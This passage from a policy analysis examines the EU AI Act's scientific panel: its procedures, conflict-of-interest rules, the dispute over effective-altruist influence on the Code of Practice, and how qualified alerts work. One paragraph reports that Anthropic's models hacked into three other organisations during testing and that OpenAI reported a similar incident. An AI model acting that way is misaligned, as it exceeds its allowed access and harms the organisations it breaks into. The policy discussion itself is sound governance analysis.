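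A rapporteur who needs information from a provider can ask the AI Office to obtain it, but only with the support of at least a third of the members (20 people on a full panel). The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see the information the provider supplies.

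The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other members receive travel expenses and, where the secretariat agrees, subsistence, but no fee for attending meetings, reading drafts or voting. Members may also start work on their own initiative, including on a qualified alert, but the regulation provides no pay for this, the panel's most independent work. The lack of pay may matter more to someone at a small non-profit than to a salaried professor.

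The AI Office can also shape the panel's work through the secretariat, which it provides together with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat handles conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The experts have other jobs and need staff to organise meetings and protect confidential files, but this arrangement makes the panel depend heavily on the institution it is supposed to warn.

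At the November meeting, the panel discussed its first work on evaluations, "socio-technical risks" and the Code's four mandatory risks: cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission also invited members to propose their own topics.

### Help for national authorities

The panel also supports the national market surveillance authorities, which check whether AI products on sale in their country follow the rules. Many of these authorities are new, and a small country may have nobody who can examine an advanced model. An authority can ask for the panel's help with a specific surveillance task, but it must send the request to the AI Office and explain why the help is necessary and proportionate.

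The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. It must consider how much time the experts have and make sure every member state gets a fair chance to use them. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors, as it does for other tasks. Under Article 69 of the Act, member states may have to pay for the experts' help, although the regulation sets no fee.

Despite the national quotas, the regulation does not entitle a country to the help of its own nationals. An Estonian authority would presumably like to work with somebody who knows Estonia and its language, but the Commission could send it a Spanish expert based in Cambridge.

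## Conflict-of-interest rules and the trade between expertise and independence

The 60 members of the scientific panel have far more detailed conflict-of-interest rules than the thirteen chairs did, even though the panel mostly gives advice and the chairs wrote rules that companies now follow. The panel's members are subject to the Act, a Commission regulation and a declaration form with eight groups of questions. The rules for the chairs were a few lines in the call for volunteers through which they applied.

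| | Chairs of the Code | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| What rules a person out | Any financial or other interest that could affect independence | Employment by a provider, or a contract with one |
| What they declare | Any direct or indirect interest | Answers to a standard form, mostly on the past five years |
| Updates | Not mentioned in the call | Before appointment and after any change |
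| Publication | Optional | Compulsory |
| Stepping aside | Not mentioned in the call | Exclusion from tasks, discussions or votes |
| Breaches | Not mentioned in the call | Dismissal possible |
| Confidentiality | Until 10 July 2030 | No end date |

### The chairs' promise

The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest to participate in the drawing-up* of the Code set an independence rule that was, as written, stricter than the panel's ban, because it covered ties to anyone, including a publisher or a campaign group. Chairs also had to commit to acting in the public interest.

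The conflict-of-interest rule was hard to apply. The call did not define an interest, set a minimum value for shareholdings, specify how far back candidates had to look or mention spouses. It also did not require chairs to report consulting clients they gained during the drafting. The AI Office may have settled some of this privately with the people it chose.

The AI Office had kept the option of publishing the chairs' declarations, but it isn't clear that it ever did. When the European Commission published the third draft, readers had to trust that the chairs had no financial interests. They could not check, for example, whether a provider was funding a chair's university department.

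The chairs' confidentiality duty covers the details of the drafting but does not seem to extend to their finances, so a chair could probably publish their declaration today.

### What panel members may not do

Article 68 of the Act requires panel members to be impartial, to take no instructions from anyone, and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's regulation, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term. Article 68 also requires each member to make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest".

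According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's draft of October 2024 would have required experts to have no conflict of interest at all. The final version, like the Act, focuses on ties to providers and does not expressly treat work for rightsholders or think tanks as a conflict. The Commission therefore has to deal with every other kind of tie case by case.

Even the ban on contracts is not entirely clear. In the regulation, it ends with the words "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission left those words out of its call for applications, which excludes anyone in a contractual relationship with a provider.

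The missing words matter because contracts with AI companies are common. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has one with OpenAI. A researcher who tests a model before its release will usually have signed a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract even if no money changes hands. Read literally, the call would exclude both people. The regulation lets the Commission ask whether the contract could affect the person's judgement. A subscription clearly couldn't, but the non-disclosure agreement is a harder case because the researcher's work may depend on early access, which the company can withdraw.

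The word "provider" causes a similar problem. Under the Act, it includes any organization that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that builds a chatbot for its students could therefore be a provider, and all its professors would then work for a provider. The Commission can't be applying the ban that way, since most of the panel's members are academics.

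The ban applies only to current ties. Under the call, candidates also had to be free of them when they applied, but there is no waiting period. Someone could have left Google days before applying to the panel, and a member may join Google the day after their term ends. For a researcher in their thirties, a possible future job may be a stronger influence than an old grant. Members must report upcoming activities, so they should disclose a job once they have agreed to take it, but wouldn't have to while they only hope to get it.

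### What they must declare

The call defines a conflict of interest as any interest that may compromise a person's capacity to give independent advice, or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so. Appearances therefore count. Candidates had to answer questions on

- jobs, consultancy, legal representation and unpaid posts in the past five years;
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies in the same period;
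- research support in the same period, for themselves or for the research organisation they belong to;
- current investments worth more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of its votes;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony, and any position in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the field;
- the interests of spouses, registered partners, children and parents;
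- anything else that could seem to undermine their independence.

The question on research is the broadest. A professor who has never taken company money must answer yes if Microsoft funded the institute where she works. "Support" includes non-monetary help, so free computing time should count. The question on opinions is also broad. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, would presumably have to list his time leading The Future Society, which campaigned for a stronger Code.

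The family question has a gap because the definition of "close family" excludes unmarried, unregistered partners. The question therefore does not cover such a partner who works at Anthropic, although a conscientious member would mention the partner under the last question.

The opening questions are almost word for word those on the European Commission's general form for expert groups, which may advise on subjects such as fisheries or tax. The AI Office did not write the questions with AI in mind, which probably explains why members do not have to say whether they have early access to unreleased models. Such access can be very valuable to an AI researcher.

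Members who report research support give the funder's name, the dates and a description, but the form doesn't require the amount either. Unless a member volunteers it, readers can't tell a travel grant from funding for a whole laboratory.

The European Commission publishes the declarations and the members' biographies in a single file on the panel's web page. Public access is limited because the call promises technical measures to keep the declarations out of search engine results, and publication lasts only as long as the person is a member. Someone examining an old decision of the panel in 2030 might find that the declarations were gone.

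Several members have past ties of the kind the five-year rule is meant to reveal. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024 and Jacob Hilton until 2023, and Karl Tuyls worked at Google DeepMind. The ban doesn't affect them, because former employees may serve. Their past jobs still matter, since the panel has already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their experience could also make them better at the work, because someone who has seen from the inside how a company tests its models knows what to ask for, and may be tougher on a former employer than an outsider would be.

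### Four typical cases

The table applies the rules to four imaginary candidates.

| Candidate | Barred? | Must declare? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor whose grant from a provider has ended | No | Yes, if within five years | None, unless the grant is still running |
| Evaluator whose firm sells tests to providers | Probably not, unless self-employed | Yes | Whether the firm's contract counts as the evaluator's own |
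| Researcher with shares in a provider | No | Yes, above €10,000 or from 5% of votes | Investment funds and staff share options |
| Employee of a charity-funded institute | No | Usually | How much to say about the charity's own money |

Suppose that Google funded a professor's research from 2021 to 2023. She may join the panel but must declare the grant. If it had ended in 2018, she would not have to declare it. A grant that is still running is a harder case. Companies normally sign research agreements with the university, so the professor herself may have no contract with Google and the ban may not apply to her. A colleague who gives Google a day's paid advice does have a contract and could be barred, even if the advice pays a thousand euros and the professor's grant is worth a million.

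The evaluator's position also depends on whether he is employed or self-employed. If he works for a testing company, the company holds the contract with the provider. A self-employed tester doing the same work would hold the contract himself, and it would be hard to argue that his main source of income could not affect his impartiality. The Commission can still keep the company's employee off the panel or away from particular tasks, because it may act on any conflict, whether or not the ban applies. If the company also sells AI-based testing software, it may itself be the provider of an AI system, and the ban would then cover everyone who works there.

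The panel includes the founders of Apollo Research and FAR.AI, two organisations that test AI models. Testing a company's model doesn't mean that the company paid for the test. But testers have another interest that the ban on ties to providers doesn't cover. If the panel advised the AI Office to demand more outside testing, it would be recommending more work for organisations like theirs. Evaluations are among the first subjects the panel has taken up.

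The AI Office has been working out separately how independent a testing organisation must be when a provider hires it to examine a model. At a workshop in July 2026 it proposed scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free of the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", and experts from 19 organisations commented on how to score this. A score works better than a yes-or-no ban because it can distinguish a firm that earns 2% of its income from OpenAI from one that earns 80%. The AI Office could use the same criteria for panel members who work at such firms.

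Owning shares isn't a job or, in the ordinary sense, a contract with the company, so the researcher in the third case may serve. The Commission would still have good reason to keep her away from anything that could affect the share price. She could hold €9,000 in each of five AI companies without having to list any of them under the question on investments. The form doesn't mention investment funds, most of which hold some Microsoft or Alphabet. Former employees may be in a different position, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or options. An unexercised option usually rests on a continuing agreement with the company, which might count as a contract.

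The ban is least likely to affect the charity's employee, because a charity that does not develop AI is not a provider. He should declare his job and normally also the charity's grant to his institute, since the question about research covers non-profit funders. It is unclear whether he must explain where the charity got its money, even if its founder became rich from shares in an AI company. The United Nations has faced this issue with its own AI panel. Ahmed (2026) investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. Critics of effective altruism make a related complaint about the EU's experts.

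### Stepping aside, and what happens after a breach

The Commission reviews each expert's declaration of interests and decides whether there is a conflict. If there is, it can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions. It may keep a member out of certain meetings, stop them from drafting an opinion, or require them to abstain from a discussion or vote.

Further checks apply once members are at work. The Commission may hire a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, but if this could make it harder for that person to carry out an existing panel task impartially, the Commission must reassign the task. A rapporteur who wants confidential information from a provider must sign a further statement, promising to use the information only for the stated purpose and describing how they will protect it.

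The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish which experts recused themselves from which matters. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions the panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no recusals. Perhaps none were necessary. A line in the minutes stating whether anyone had stepped aside would make this clear and protect members with past ties to either company from unfair suspicion.

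Recusals could make it harder to pass a qualified alert, which needs the support of a simple majority of the members, or 31 people on a full panel. If twelve members had to abstain because of ties to the company concerned, 31 of the remaining 48 would have to vote in favour, or nearly two-thirds. A company with ties to many AI researchers would then be somewhat safer from an alert than a newcomer with none. The panel could reduce the problem by leaving recused members out of the count in its rules of procedure, but the regulation may not allow this, because it refers to a majority of "the members", not of those entitled to vote.

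If a member breaches the independence rules, for example by making a false declaration, the AI Office "may take all appropriate measures", including dismissal. The Commission can then appoint a replacement from its reserve list of applicants who met the criteria. The regulation sets no fine and has no rule on what happens to advice that the dismissed member helped to write.

The same penalty applies to breaches of confidentiality. The panel's duty lasts longer than the chairs' because it includes the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials and committee members, which continues after they leave. The chairs must keep confidential how they and the AI Office wrote a public document, while panel members mainly have to protect companies' secrets and security-sensitive information. The case for indefinite secrecy is much stronger for the information panel members protect.

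### Why it is hard to find experts without ties

Universities used to build many of the most important AI systems, but they can no longer afford to. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Science, 2023) that companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model has therefore worked for a provider. Outsiders who have studied one closely often needed the provider's permission, computing power or money.

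Before the Commission adopted the panel's rules, the Irish civil liberties group ICCL argued in a letter to the Commission that AI companies had spent years capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." This position directly challenged the Act, which tells the AI Office to manage conflicts.

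One of the letter's sources is *The Grey Hoodie Project* by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), which compares large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They looked up AI professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They argue that such funding can shape which questions researchers ask and help a company find academics who already agree with it. A company that funds sympathetic researchers doesn't need to change their minds, so they can truthfully say that the money did not affect their views.

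The study is better evidence that ties are common than that they distort advice. The professors worked at leading North American universities, which may attract more company money than most European ones. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because tobacco companies paid scientists to cast doubt on a known danger, whereas some of the research that AI companies fund is about the dangers of their own products. A researcher with such a grant may or may not go easy on the company that paid for it.

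ICCL's letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, a senior American competition official, as saying that it is "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", yet it concludes that the Commission would have no difficulty finding a panel of excellent and impartial experts. Both claims could be true if Europe's public research funding has kept its academics unusually independent. But ICCL offers no evidence of that for the study of frontier models, where the shortage of independent experts is worst.

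Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who helped negotiate the Act, took the opposite view in Tech Policy Press. He wrote that the best people in the field often have research grants, policy work or red-teaming contracts (paid attempts to make a model misbehave). He thought this acceptable if enough of the panel's members had no such ties and the panel was "impartial as a group". The final rules are closer to his position than to ICCL's, except that members who personally sign a red-teaming contract with a provider during their term risk dismissal.

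Conflicted experts can contribute without having a vote. ICCL suggested placing them on the Advisory Forum, where companies and campaigners openly represent interests. The panel can also invite them to a hearing, and the Commission has to publish who took part and what the panel concluded. A hearing works well for knowledge that a person can pass on in an afternoon, such as how companies usually filter training data, but less well when the panel needs someone to spend weeks designing a test.

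### What the medicines and food agencies do

The EU has faced this problem for decades with medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency relies on outside scientists to judge new drugs, and the leading specialists in a disease have often run trials for drug companies.

ICCL pointed to a 2024 Court of Justice judgment, D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA. D&A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and the Commission refused on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The Court annulled the refusal, partly because an expert the agency had consulted had a conflict of interest involving a rival product. D&A Pharma did not have to prove that the expert was biased.

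The judgment is a problem for Zenner's idea of group impartiality, since one expert's conflict can be enough to taint the advice. A provider facing a fine could search the panel's declarations for a member with ties to a competitor and challenge the fine on that basis. ICCL's claim that such challenges "will" succeed if the panel isn't objectively impartial seems too confident. The medicines agency's experts assess the product that the Commission then approves or refuses, whereas a panel alert may only start an inquiry, after which the Commission gathers its own evidence and hears the company. The comparison with the medicines agency is stronger when the panel's advice is closer to the final decision.

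The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has gone further than the AI panel in setting limits. Its 2017 independence policy introduced a two-year waiting period for experts leaving certain industry roles and capped private money at 25% of the research budget an expert manages. The current rules, EFSA (2025), replaced a 2018 decision and follow a new independence policy from June 2024.

EFSA also collects a figure that the AI panel's form leaves out, the effect of an interest on a person's annual earnings. In *Declaration of interests*, Reyna (2026) lists an unpaid seat on a Commission advisory board and gives its effect on his annual earnings as 0%. Agustín Reyna sits on EFSA's management board, not one of its scientific panels, but the idea would transfer easily to the AI panel. Readers learn much more from a percentage than from a funder's name, and the percentage doesn't reveal anyone's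 salary.

Stricter rules have not ended the arguments. In *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024), Testbiotech complains that many researchers on the agency's new panel for genetically engineered organisms had helped to develop such plants, and that some had industry links. Testbiotech campaigns on genetic engineering and is not neutral, but its complaint shows how critics turn to experts' careers and convictions once an agency has dealt with payments. Excluding researchers who have developed genetically engineered plants may leave a panel knowing less about what can go wrong with them.

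There do not seem to be good figures on how much expertise either agency lost when it tightened its rules. The closest available figure is from Corporate Europe Observatory, which found in 2017 that 46% of the experts on EFSA's panels had financial conflicts of interest under the group's own strict definition. If EFSA had adopted that definition immediately, it would have had to replace nearly half of its panel experts. Some of the replacements might have been just as good, so the count gives an upper limit on the loss.

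The Commission could produce a better estimate for AI by counting how many strong candidates for the scientific panel it turned away because of a contract, a grant or a shareholding. It has a declaration of interests from every applicant, but under its privacy rules it may keep their data only until the panel's term ends in 2028.

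## The dispute over effective-altruist influence

Some of the experts and officials behind the EU's rules for general-purpose AI have spent much of their careers on catastrophic risk, a field that effective altruists have done a lot to fund. Critics suspect that the movement has shaped which dangers the EU takes most seriously. Their suspicion combines three claims: that people in key positions had ties to the movement, that the Code puts catastrophes ahead of rights, and that it does so because of those ties. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can have ties to the movement without changing the Code on its behalf.

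### What effective altruism is and why it funds work on AI

Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities that achieve the most per dollar.

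The same arithmetic led many of them to AI. A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 lives if we count only the 8 billion or so people now alive. If we count 100 trillion people who might live later, it saves 100 million, far more than any hospital could. Longtermism is the view that such distant effects should dominate our decisions, but people can worry about AI without holding it. For someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, the expected loss is already 80 million lives.

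In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) disputes that AI was a late addition to effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement that name. By 2006 Ord was working with Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If Crary is right, the movement grew partly out of concern about AI and did not simply arrive at that concern by calculation.

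The best-known funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has put $336 million into AI safety research, according to *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025).

### Who made the accusation, and against whom

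An earlier version of the accusation came from Washington. In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that their network was pushing "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda and could crowd out other worries.

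Critics of the Code hardly used this argument against the chairs while the chairs were drafting it. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, published in early 2025, Laura Caroli, who had worked on the AI Act for Benifei, divided the civil society participants into "effective altruists or long-termists", traditional consumer and rights groups, and rightsholders. These organisations commented on the drafts but did not write them.

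During the drafting, nobody seems to have publicly accused a named chair of serving the effective-altruist movement. Opponents in industry had a reason to discredit the chairs, but a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, just calls them "members of civil society". Chatham House's August 2025 review of the complaints mentioned privileged access for American companies and weaker protection of rights, but not effective altruism. People in Brussels may have made the accusation privately, but it is hard to test without knowing who made it or whom they accused.

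The accusation became specific in March 2026 and now concerned the regulator's own staff. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had "effective altruism links". He described the movement as competing with an AI ethics tradition focused on human rights, and thought its growing influence could affect how the Commission regulates companies. His public summary does not name the officials or define "links", which could range from receiving a salary to attending a conference.

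The Commission appointed the scientific panel two months later. The closest thing to a charge against it is Ahmed's investigation of the UN's AI panel. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest on its own panel, but that is not evidence about the EU panel's 60 members.

### The documented links

Markus Anderljung has the clearest career link to effective altruism among the chairs, because Campos places him at GovAI, which began as part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. His job shows that he worked in a field the movement helped to build, but not what he believes or who paid his salary.

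Other evidence is weaker. Matthias Samwald individually signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but so did employees of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His signature shows that he worries about severe risks, as one would expect of someone who agreed to write rules on them.

Asking about the chairs' funding is fairer than asking about their beliefs. The chairs were unpaid, so a donor to one of their employers may in effect have paid for some of their time. Their declarations of interests could show how much this mattered, if the AI Office or the chairs published them.

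No named chair has been publicly accused, so there are no personal replies to weigh. A member of an AI safety organisation did defend the chairs in a comment on *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum close to the movement. The post had raised the fear that the rules would favour copyright and bias over existential risk. The commenter called almost all the chairs "respected governance researchers", but also denied that AI safety was under-represented in the EU and thought it would be easier to argue the opposite.

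There is better evidence that effective altruists wanted jobs at the AI Office. An anonymous post on the movement's main forum, *Current paths to impact in EU AI policy* (2024), called working there "overall the largest opportunity for impact" and urged readers to encourage talented friends to apply. The author wanted the largest risks and the largest companies, such as OpenAI and Meta, to get the most supervision. The author stayed anonymous because discussing such plans openly could damage their reputation.

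The post proves an intention but not that it succeeded. It also recommended working at several Brussels think tanks, including The Future Society, which Nicolas Moës, now the panel's vice-chair, has led, and CEPS, which had Google and Meta as corporate members. Being on that list therefore doesn't make an organisation part of the movement.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the backgrounds of three people in the safety unit. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research institute RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy has paid for fellows at RAND, but RAND is large and does most of its work for the US government, so having worked there is a distant link to effective altruism. Transformer discloses a link of its own, as its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute.

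Three careers are too few to confirm a claim about "many" officials in a unit of more than 40. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Her reply doesn't rebut Bertuzzi's claim, because the MEP had asked about technical capacity, and a cybersecurity expert can also be an effective altruist.

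The unit could have attracted many effective altruists without anyone planning it. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small". Recent posts paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. People who think the work might prevent a catastrophe have a stronger reason to accept the lower salary. Their views could still affect which cases the office takes up.

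The panel members' research topics are also easier to document than their funding. Some members, such as Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, work on severe risks, while the ten from ELLIS belong to a much broader research network. Unlike the chairs, all the panel's members have published declarations, so critics can check these for grants instead of guessing at funding from job titles.

### The Code's list and the one in the Act

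Recital 110, in the AI Act's preamble, gives examples of systemic risk. It creates no duties, but it helps to interpret the articles that do. The table compares the recital's main examples with the risks that every signatory of the Code's safety chapter must treat as systemic.

| Risk named in Recital 110 | On the Code's mandatory list? |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Yes |
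| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes |
| Loss of control over a model that departs from human intent | Yes |
| Disinformation and harm to democratic processes | Partly, through harmful manipulation |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | No |
| Harm to privacy | No |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Not as separate risks |

The Code favours catastrophic risks, since providers may decide that a risk outside its mandatory list is not systemic. Three of the four risks on that list are among those that worry effective altruists most.

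Lawmakers had named all these three risks in the recital, so the chairs did not have to bring them in from outside the law. But the same passage also names bias and privacy, and doesn't rank them lower. The chairs therefore needed another basis for their ranking, and they cited the Act's definition of systemic risk, which emphasizes high-impact capabilities.

The recital attributes the identification of these risks to "international approaches", and its wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. Article 56 also says that a code should take international approaches into account, and the chairs cited this instruction in their third draft. They had a legal reason to use such lists, whatever their own views.

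In December 2024 CDT objected that the first draft put cyber attacks and weapons at the top of its list of risks and discrimination at the bottom. It called this order "backwards" and asked the chairs either to put the risks with the strongest evidence first or to state that the order was random. The chairs may have followed the recital, which also mentions weapons and cyber attacks before bias.

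Two changes in the second draft fit poorly with the theory that the movement controlled the text. The first draft's list of risks had included the automated use of AI in research, which could speed up the development of more powerful models. Hugging Face objected that this was not a risk in itself, and the chairs left it off the second draft's list. The chairs also limited the cases in which a provider needed outside assessors before release. CSIS reports that longtermist organisations wanted such assessments to be mandatory, while industry found them too burdensome.

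### Which risks should come first

Human-rights groups make two arguments. In the first, they accept the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, but dispute the estimates. CDT saw little evidence in 2024 that models made weapons or cyber attacks much more dangerous than existing technology did, while many studies had already found bias in models that people were using. It feared that providers, especially small ones, would spend limited resources on unlikely disasters.

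Hugging Face made a similar point about ordinary failures on a very large scale. It gave the example of AI-written code causing a global outage like the one involving the security company CrowdStrike. It also worried about models that summarise a person's history for officials deciding on unemployment benefits. Such failures could harm millions of people without anyone intending harm or losing control of a model.

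The other argument is against the calculation itself. Loi and colleagues object that estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and that multiplying them by trillions of future lives creates false precision. In their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. They add that such violations can themselves lead to catastrophe by eroding democracy until a society can no longer coordinate against serious threats. They still consider it appropriate for OpenAI and Anthropic to prioritise tests for severe chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

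The case for putting severe risks first is strongest where the harm is irreversible and only the provider can prevent it. An employer can test a recruitment tool for bias, and a rejected applicant can go to court, but nobody can recall a weapon design once a model has produced it. The safety chapter also covers only the most capable models, so it would not apply to much weaker ones that can still discriminate against job applicants. This argument has limits, because an employer may be unable to remove a bias that a model acquired in training.

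Later events weakened part of the rights groups' case. CDT had described loss of control as poorly defined and lacking clear evidence, and Hugging Face had called it speculative. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, days after OpenAI reported a similar incident. The chairs did not need an ideological reason to list cyber attacks and loss of control, since both turned out to be real problems within about a year of the Code's publication, but this does not weaken the evidence of bias.

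According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The subject is close to the one the chairs left off their list in December 2024.

### Whether the links shaped the Code

The same nine people wrote every draft of the safety rules. They listed discrimination among the main systemic risks in the first two drafts and demoted it in the third. Their careers and convictions presumably changed little between December and March, so these alone cannot explain the demotion.

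Industry pressure grew in those months. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional item on the list of risks, and the lobbying paper in the German register proposed limiting the list to risks that providers could effectively mitigate "at the model level". Providers often cannot do this for bias, because it depends on how a customer uses the model. As with the other lobbying, the match does not prove that the chairs acted on the request.

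The critics of the third draft did not blame effective altruists either. Caroli had written about the movement's part in the process earlier that year, yet she and her co-authors concluded that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests" (Lazaro Cabrera et al.). Brando Benifei told Fortune (2025) that he saw pressure from the United States. Caroli and Benifei both wanted the rights provisions restored and had good reason to name effective altruists too if they thought the movement was responsible.

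Ties to the movement could more plausibly explain why weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control stayed in every draft, but there are simpler explanations. The Act's preamble names all three, and Hugging Face pointed out that the largest developers' safety frameworks already focused on these topics. The chairs could therefore expect the companies to accept them.

The chairs also came from different backgrounds. Marietje Schaake had been a member of the European Parliament and worked on technology policy, and Yoshua Bengio was a prominent AI researcher before the term "effective altruism" was coined. These differences make it less likely that one movement's programme united the nine, though they could still have shared some assumptions.

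A critic could answer that the rival explanations are also products of the movement. Effective altruists took jobs at the companies that wrote the safety frameworks, as Forlini describes, and Open Philanthropy paid for people who worked on AI policy in Washington. On this view, the movement influenced the Code long before anyone appointed the chairs. This may well be partly true, but it is a different accusation. If the movement helped persuade companies and governments that these risks were serious, replacing a few chairs would have done little to change that.

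It is too early to judge Bertuzzi's concern about enforcement, because the AI Office has had the power to fine providers only since August 2026. If it investigates several companies over weapons and cyber risks in the next few years and none over discrimination or privacy, his concern will look better founded, although the Code's priorities would also lead the office to focus on those risks.

### Who gains from the accusation

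By September 2026, attacking effective altruism had become part of the US government's case against regulating AI. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini reports that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. A provider that dislikes the Code's safety tests also benefits if the tests seem to reflect the doctrine of a small group. Rights organisations have a more respectable interest in criticising the movement, since they compete with AI safety groups for regulators' attention.

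Loi and colleagues think the movement helps the industry, because its focus on distant extinction distracts from harms that companies could have to answer for now. American officials complain that it holds the industry back. The Code doesn't fit either description well. It requires the largest developers to test for catastrophic risks now, at their own expense, but gives them more discretion in dealing with discrimination.

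People on both sides have motives, including effective altruists who would rather not discuss their influence, but those motives don't make their claims false. The AI Office could answer much of Bertuzzi's charge by publishing the previous employers and research funders of the safety unit's senior officials, as it already does for the panel's members.

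## How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the strongest formal step the scientific panel can take. The panel uses it to warn the AI Office about a particular general-purpose AI model, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. An alert gives the Commission no new authority, because the Commission can use every power an alert might lead to without waiting for one. But it does let the panel make officials take a decision they might otherwise put off.

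### The two grounds

Under the law as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, one of a series of web pages with the text of the Act, the panel may issue an alert where it "has reason to suspect" either of two things:

- a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level";
- a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel doesn't have to prove anything, which makes sense because the Commission has powers of investigation and the panel doesn't.

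The first ground requires a risk of harm that is concrete and exists at EU level. A general worry that models are getting better at hacking would hardly be concrete, but a test in which a named model broke into widely used hospital software probably would be. A fault in one hospital's chatbot would not be an EU-level risk. The model doesn't have to be among the most advanced, and Article 90 doesn't require the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The panel could therefore try to use this ground for large-scale discrimination, which the Code lets providers set aside. However, the article's title refers to "systemic risks", which is an argument against that reading.

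The second ground is that the panel suspects a model meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. A model can meet them in two ways: it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Read literally, the second route makes the ground partly circular, because the panel would have to suspect that the Commission had already made the decision the alert is meant to prompt. The preamble's wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, is more sensible, since it requires the panel to suspect that a model meets the criteria "that would lead to a classification".

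The choice of ground matters more than it should, because the European Commission's *Article 52* mentions designation only after an alert on the first ground, and the article on evaluations also cites only that ground. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the second ground is the one about classification. It should do little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a careful panel would cite the first ground whenever the evidence allowed.

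### Drafting the alert and voting on it

The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel allows members to start preparing an alert "at any time" and sets no minimum number of members to begin. The Commission doesn't have to appoint a rapporteur for the work, so volunteers may end up drafting an alert among themselves.

Panel members can use their own tests, published research or information from outsiders. They can also ask for a hearing, but its participants and conclusions become public. A hearing is therefore better for learning about a type of risk than for examining one company's model, unless the panel wants the company to know it is being examined.

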